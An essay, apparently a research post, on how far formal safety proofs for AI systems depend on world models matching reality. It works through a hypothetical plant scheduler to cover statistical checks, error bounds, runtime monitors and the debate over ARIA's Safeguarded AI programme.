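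On the eve of the 2020 election, the *Economist* model gave Biden a 96% chance of winning, according to *So what's with that claim that Biden has a 96% chance* (2020). Biden's win refuted neither this forecast nor FiveThirtyEight's. National Review had already quoted Gelman's admission that his *Economist* model "was not designed to make sense in the tails". In *Some challenges with existing election forecasting methods* (2023), he concluded that the model seemed to have been overconfident and that FiveThirtyEight's had no such bias.

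More elections will not settle the matter soon. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculate that a forecaster who is right 75% of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone tossing a coin. Separating a perfectly calibrated forecaster with 89% accuracy from a rival with 85% would take 2,588 years. Counting each state as a separate test hardly helps. With N states and T elections, the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy is

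σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

where σ² is the variance for a single state and ρ is the correlation between a forecaster's errors in two states in the same election. Adding states shrinks only the first term. The operator who pools records from 20 plants has the same problem. If breakdowns at different plants had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the plants share a power grid, the 20 plants would provide about as much information as two independent ones. The eight years needed for a bound would become roughly 80.

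### Evidence from outside the records

The engineers can run experiments instead of waiting. In reality B, the first deliberate power cut would stop about 20 machines and make the danger obvious. If the machines at a better-built plant kept running through 60 such tests, the probability that a power cut causes an overload would be below 4.9%, with 95% confidence. If the grid company's records show one power cut in 1,000 days, power cuts add at most 0.000049 to the daily risk. Adding the 0.0000465 from ordinary days brings the total to at most 0.000095, just within the limit. Two months of daily tests would then provide assurance that would otherwise take 153 years of records. This result assumes that a planned power cut has the same effects as a real one, which may come with a storm or a heat wave, and that the machines have no other common cause of failure.

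Experiments are also the best way to learn the effects of untried actions. A week of maintenance on busy days should produce about 7 faults if maintenance lowers the rate and about 21 if only the workload matters. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* similarly recommends that developers validate simulation-trained systems in the real world before deploying them.

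Extreme value models extrapolate from moderately bad days to very bad ones. They work best on a continuous quantity that could cause a breakdown, such as the daily peak temperature in the cabinet that houses the power supply. The modeller picks a high threshold u and fits a generalised Pareto distribution, the family that PSIS-LOO uses for its weights, to the amounts x by which readings exceed it:

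Pr(reading > u + x | reading > u) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ measures the typical size of the excesses, and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. If ξ is negative, the tail has an upper limit.

Suppose that in ten years of records the temperature passed 60 °C on 36 days, about 1% of the total, and that σ is 2 °C. The engineers want to know the temperature that the cabinet exceeds on one day in 10,000. It is 66 °C if ξ is −0.2, 69 °C if ξ is 0, and 75 °C if ξ is 0.2. The standard error of ξ from 36 excesses is about 0.17, so the engineers can't distinguish between these values using the records. If the power supply fails at 72 °C, they don't know whether the plant meets its specification. The method also assumes that the hottest days have the same causes as other hot days. It would be useless on the fault counts of a quiet record from reality B, because the worst ordinary days,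 with six or seven faults, have nothing to do with the power supply.

Expert judgement can add cases that the plant's own records lack. An electrician who has looked after ten similar plants for ten years has seen 36,500 plant-days. If she remembers four breakdowns, that suggests a rate of about one per 9,000 plant-days. To use this rate, the engineers have to assume that the other plants are similar and that she remembers every breakdown. They should ask which plants she has in mind and check any surviving logs.

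Engineers can run a stress scenario without knowing how likely it is. They assume that the power has failed, run the world model from there, and see whether the crew can cope. This can expose a weakness even when nobody can estimate how often it would occur, and the operator can rewrite the specification to require that the plant survive a power failure. But the simulation has to be accurate in conditions it has never been tested in, and somebody has to think of the scenario. Engineers therefore also need to watch for unfamiliar conditions while the scheduler is running.

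Physical limits are the strongest remedy where they exist. A tank that holds 500 litres can't spill 600, whatever distribution the modeller chose for spills. Engineers can also build such limits into the plant. If they divide the 20 machines among five separate power supplies, each of which fails on one day in 1,000, one failure stops only four machines, and an overload needs six more faults that day. The probability of ten or more faults drops from 0.00105 to about 0.00008, which meets the specification even though power supply failures are now five times as frequent. The calculation assumes that the five supplies fail independently. If one storm can take out three of them, 12 machines stop at once, and the plant stays within its limit only if such storms happen less than once in about 50,000 days.

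## What a checked model adds to a safety proof

A safety proof gives the probability of harm in the model, but the engineers need the probability at the plant. The gap between the two has an upper limit. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

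Harm is one such event, so

Pr(harm in reality) ≤ Pr(harm in the model) + TV(model, reality)

The proof covers only the model's risk, which for the plant is 0.0000465 a day. The specification allows 0.0001, so the distance can be at most 0.0000535.

| | Distance for one day | Upper bound on the risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality A | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.0059 |
| Reality B | 0.001 | 0.00105 | 0.00105 |

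In reality B the bound is almost exact, because the model and the plant differ only on overload days. In reality A it is very loose, because two thirds of the distance comes from days without any fault, which are more common than the model predicts and do no harm.

The distance is also hard to establish. Even if the engineers knew that the counts were Poisson, they would have to know the rate to within 0.0002 faults a day, which would take about 50 million days of records to estimate. Yet an error of that size would change the probability of a ten-fault day by only 0.00000004. They could avoid needing such a precise rate by comparing only the model's probability of a ten-fault day with the real one, but then they would need to know the real one, which they built the model to find.

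The distance between the model's records and the plant's usually grows over longer periods. In reality B, it is 0.095 for 100 days and 0.31 for a year. In reality A, it exceeds 0.9 within 100 days.

The same distance limits the power of any check, which can exceed the check's false-alarm rate by at most the distance between the two distributions of records. Suppose the plant differs from the model by 0.0000535 a day, just enough to use up the proof's margin. Over 100 days the distance is then at most 0.0054, so a check with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the difference at most 5.5% of the time.

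### Where could ε come from?

The formula (1 − ε)^n from the first section follows from the same idea. If the distance is at most ε at every step, whatever has happened before, the model can be paired with reality so that they agree at each step with probability at least 1 − ε. They then agree for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, and as long as they agree, a system that is safe in the model is safe in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues present this in a footnote as "a very simple example". The formula assumes that the proof leaves no risk within the model, and it counts every disagreement as a violation.

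Raising the plant's one-year guarantee from 69% to 99% would require lowering ε from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 36,000. A controller that acts every second takes 31.5 million steps a year, so the same 99% guarantee would require an ε of about 1 in 3 billion.

None of the checks in the earlier sections gives ε directly. Simulation-based calibration tests the code, cross-validation ranks models, and a posterior predictive p-value is not the share of days on which the model is wrong. The closest substitute is to count failures on held-back days. Suppose the engineers count any day with more than twelve faults as a failure of the model, and 1,000 held-back days contain none. The rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.003, which guarantees only a 0.33 probability of a safe year. That figure covers only failures that show up in a single day's count. In reality A, the model is slightly wrong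 every day, yet 40% of 1,000-day records contain no day with more than twelve faults.

The same question applies to world models written by language models. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) have a language model write an environment's rules as a program. They accept the program if it parses, runs on a set of test cases without breaking declared invariants and, optionally, passes a second model's review. In three small environments with known rules, accepted programs reproduced all 24 simulations of 20 steps exactly. A language model that predicted one step at a time reproduced none exactly, because if it has probability ε of an error at each step, its chance of making no errors over t steps is (1 − ε)^t.

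"Verified" here means only that a program passed these tests. When a weaker language model wrote the code, every program passed the tests, although none had all its branches right. Schwoebel and colleagues call a world with subtly wrong rules "a confidently-wrong teacher". A mistake also recurs whenever the simulation reaches the faulty branch, so errors at different steps aren't independent.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

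An alternative is to put a probability on the whole argument being wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who point out that an expert's calculated probability really applies "given that their argument is watertight". The full probability is

Pr(harm) = Pr(harm | sound) × Pr(sound) + Pr(harm | flawed) × Pr(flawed)

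When the calculated risk is tiny, most of the total risk comes from the possibility that the safety assessment is flawed. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10^(−40) when discussing disasters at particle colliders. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* concludes that the upper bound on the risk mostly reflects the chance that the assessment is wrong, and cites research that found flawed statistical results in one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) adds that cautious parameter values are not enough, because an estimate also has to withstand errors in the theory, the model and the calculation.

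If the only possible flaw in the plant's model is that reality A holds, the total risk stays within the limit as long as the engineers give reality A a probability below 0.9%. If the only possible flaw is reality B, they can allow it about 5%. If the counts really are Poisson, 100 days of records typically cut the odds of reality A by a factor of about 8,000, so the checks easily settle whether reality A holds. The same records cut the odds of reality B by a factor of only 1.1, so engineers who began by thinking it as likely as the Poisson model would still give it a probability of 47%, well above the 5% they can allow.

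### Is a loose model enough?

Researchers' disagreements about safety proofs are largely about the gap between a model and the world. In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that proofs about AI systems "will not be guarantees about the world itself" and would cover only simplified, uncertain representations of it. His example was the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers had verified the onboard software, but their proof did not guarantee a safe landing or even rule out a defective transistor in the computer.

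Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who likes formal verification and maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model doesn't have to be exact. It can be a sound overapproximation, a deliberately loose model that allows everything the real system can do. For example, a model might claim only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true without predicting the temperature.

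The formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues allows for this. Their world model can return a set of probability distributions for each state and action, and the specification has to hold for every one of them. They suggest using such sets for people, whose behaviour is too complex to predict. The bound on harm then becomes

Pr(harm in reality) ≤ highest Pr(harm) in the set + distance from reality to the nearest member of the set

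If the set contains reality, the distance is zero. But enlarging the set to include reality can also raise the highest probability of harm.

If the engineers let the fault rate take any value up to 2.19 a day and change unpredictably from day to day, the highest risk of ten or more faults is 0.000097, so the proof still succeeds. In reality A, however, the rate is above 2.19 on 36% of days. To cover all but one day in 10,000, the engineers would have to allow rates up to 11.8, where the probability of ten or more faults is 74%, and the proof would fail by a huge margin. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting below Ammann's reply, calls it "risible" to claim that sound approximations can be feasible without being vacuous.

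However, engineers can sometimes build a useful limit on faults into the design. If a safety switch stops each machine for the day at its first fault, and the scheduler may run only nine of the 20 machines each day, there can't be ten faults in a day. The model can then allow any combination of the running machines to fail, so the proof holds in both realities, but more than half the plant's capacity goes unused. Ammann describes a similar tradeoff. To show that a virus can't infect people, she proposes checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, instead of simulating a whole body. She notes that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

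Soundness is itself a claim about the world, however. One reading of 51 degrees refutes the claim that the temperature stays below 50, but no number of lower readings proves it. After 10,000 lower readings, by the rule of three, the chance that the next one is 50 or higher could still be 0.03%, provided that conditions stay the same. In the nine-machine design, the proof depends on the safety switch working. The loose model's real advantage is that the engineers can test a switch far more easily than the distribution of faults.

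Ammann also replies, as do Dalrymple and colleagues, that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions that could be false, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Their example is a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without an intervention. That record is little evidence of future safety if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. This is a good answer to anyone who would reject proofs and rely on testing, but it doesn't help the engineer who needs a value for ε, because an explicit assumption can still be false.

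Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, accurate world models must be possible. That seems to prove less than they need, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety model has to cover everything that could go wrong. A model can also predict well without anyone being able to show that it is adequate. Jie Zou, a researcher at the University of York, makes a related distinction between prediction and assurance in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (2026). Zou explains that a model may learn that poor visibility goes with collisions, but a safety argument requires knowing what happens when visibility gets worse or a sensor degrades.

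Both sides accept that the approach has limits. Ammann thinks it suits fields that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but does not consider it promising for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates describe closed domains when asked whether the method is feasible, and powerful general AI when asked why it matters. The plant is the kind of closed domain Ammann has in mind, and even there the engineers have trouble with a single probability.

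### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The levels also differ in how engineers could check them:

| Level | World model | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | Test the AI system itself |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Compare its simulations and predictions with data; nobody can read its assumptions |
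| 2 | A learned generator of causal models | Also see whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed |
| 3 | One or more causal models that experts have fully audited | Every check in the earlier sections, plus the audit |
| 4 | A model formally verified as a sound abstraction of physical laws | Check the derivation, then measure the starting conditions |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing to check |

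The plant's Stan program would be at level 3 once experts had audited it. A batch of programs from a language model is closer to level 2, and the test for that level would check whether enough of the programs include a breakdown term.

Level 4 does not fully remove the statistical problem, although it seems to. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that even perfect physics would not settle whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells, which researchers have to infer from data. Similarly, the laws of electricity are not enough to work out which machines at the plant share a power supply.

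Level 5 suits claims about what a program outputs, such as "the scheduler never assigns a machine more than 20 hours a day". A limit on actual faults can't hold in every possible world, because in some worlds every machine breaks. A system can mix levels, using strict models of its sensors and weaker models of the people around it.

### A predictive check that never stops

The engineers can keep testing the model after the scheduler starts work. Each morning the model predicts the number of faults that day, and each evening the engineers compare the prediction with the actual count. Since every prediction comes before its data, they never test a prediction against data used to make it.

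A simple daily test would raise too many false alarms. Even at a level of 1 in 1,000, it would have a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year and a 97% chance in ten years. A likelihood-ratio test avoids this. The engineers choose an alternative model and multiply together the daily ratios of the two models' probabilities:

M_t = [q(y_1)/p(y_1)] × [q(y_2)/p(y_2)] × … × [q(y_t)/p(y_t)]

y_i is the count on day i, p is its probability under the proof's model and q its probability under the alternative. If the proof's model is right, each ratio has an average of Σ p(y) × q(y)/p(y) = Σ q(y) = 1. M therefore behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets at fair odds without borrowing. By Ville's inequality, the gambler's chance of ever reaching £1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the game lasts. The engineers sound the alarm when M reaches 1,000, so their chance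 of ever having a false alarm has the same limit.

In reality A, with the negative binomial as the alternative, the logarithm of M rises by 0.135 a day on average. The alarm goes off when it reaches ln(1,000), or 6.9, which takes about 51 days, with a standard deviation of roughly 37 days. Over 51 days, the plant has a 26% chance of at least one day with ten or more faults, so the alarm may come too late to prevent the first overload. But it would keep the engineers from spending years relying on the false proof.

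In reality B, the first sign is the breakdown itself. An alternative with one breakdown per 1,000 days loses about 0.001 a day while the records show no breakdown and gains about 21 on the day one occurs, enough to set off the alarm. The monitor can't prevent that breakdown, but it can prompt the engineers to act before the next one, on average about 1,000 days later.

A monitor with only the negative binomial as its alternative could miss even the breakdown. On ordinary Poisson days, ln M falls by about 0.09 a day, so after 1,000 such days it is around −90. A day with 20 faults raises it by only 18. The engineers can solve this by splitting the gambler's £1 equally between the two alternatives. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, and detecting reality A takes about 56 days instead of 51.

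*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses the same inequality to bound harm while an agent operates. The method starts with a list of theories, each with a prior probability, and updates them as data arrive. If the true theory is on the list with prior probability P, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior never falls below δP. A cautious operator can therefore keep every theory whose posterior is above a threshold just under δP, and act on the most pessimistic one.

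For the plant, suppose the list contains only the Poisson model and reality B, each with a prior probability of one half. With δ at 5%, δP is 0.025, so the engineers could set the threshold at 0.02. They would start with reality B's risk of 0.00105, so they would not let the scheduler run. After nearly eleven years without a breakdown, they could drop reality B. This caution is justified, but the method's guarantee fails under misspecification, when the true theory isn't on the list.

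### Checking each step against a loose model

A Poisson model allows any count, so no single day's count can prove it wrong. A model that sets firm limits is easier to monitor. If the plant's model allows the temperature in the power supply's cabinet to rise by at most 2 °C a minute, one rise of 3 °C in a minute proves the model wrong, perhaps early enough to switch the machines off safely.

ModelPlex, a method for systems that combine software with physical processes, turns this into part of the proof. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of a safety model for self-driving cars, describes the steps:

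1. Before operation, prove that every state the model can reach from an approved starting state is safe.
2. During operation, measure the state before and after each step.
3. Check whether the model allows the change between them. If it does, the new state inherits the safety proof.
4. If it doesn't, hand control to a fallback.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that the measurements are necessary because a second model, added to justify the first, would also have to be shown to match reality. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) reports that its monitors detect violations as early as possible, so that, in the model, a fallback that intervenes immediately could still recover.

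A monitor that only counts faults works when trouble builds up gradually, but in reality B about 20 machines stop together, which leaves no time to react. A monitor that also measures the cabinet's temperature might give a warning if overheating causes the power supply to fail.

The backup needs its own safety argument too. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can just switch off the controller of a moving car, so a trustworthy backup has to bring the car to a safe state. They want the backup's world model to make weaker assumptions than the main model does. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still recover, rather than prove that the advanced controller is always safe.

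Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. With ε at 0.001, the guarantee is 99.3% for one week, but over 52 such weeks in a row it falls to about 69%, the same as for a single year-long approval. Short approvals help only if engineers learn something between one approval and the next that would reveal a wrong model before it causes harm.

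### Why would a guarantee need a monitor?

In the same comment, Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". He is right if "guarantee" means that harm is impossible in the real world. Another commenter similarly objects that the name "guaranteed safe AI" doesn't suggest one imperfect layer of protection among several.

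The objection is weaker against a conditional guarantee. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) distinguishes verification, which proves that a model has some property under stated conditions, from validation, which compares those conditions with what happens in an experiment. At the plant, the monitor tests whether the conditions hold, and the proof shows what follows while they do. Advocates could avoid much of the dispute by stating the conditions of each guarantee.

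### ARIA's change of course

The largest practical test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with Dalrymple as its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only with a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

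In November 2025 the programme cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for this workflow. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities needed anyway. He also believed it was more likely than not that no team would be selected.

Ammann's revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026 moves the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for mathematical modelling and verification. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and aims to make society more resilient instead. The first applications are in cybersecurity, with energy, transport and medical devices to follow as the tools mature.

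Software is a good place to start because the program being verified is also the program that runs, so less depends on a model of the outside world. Ammann instead cites the urgency created by AI's growing ability to attack computer systems, and past successes such as seL4, a formally verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Moving on to energy grids will bring back the problem of matching a model to a physical system.

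The thesis treats run-time monitoring as an additional layer of defence, which checks whether new observations are consistent with the mathematical model and reports anomalies that may affect safety. It also predicts that as computers do more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore calls for tools that help people audit these by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. A proof checker can confirm the probability of 0.0000465 in the plant's program, but an auditor has to judge whether `faults ~ poisson(lambda)` describes machines that share a power supply.
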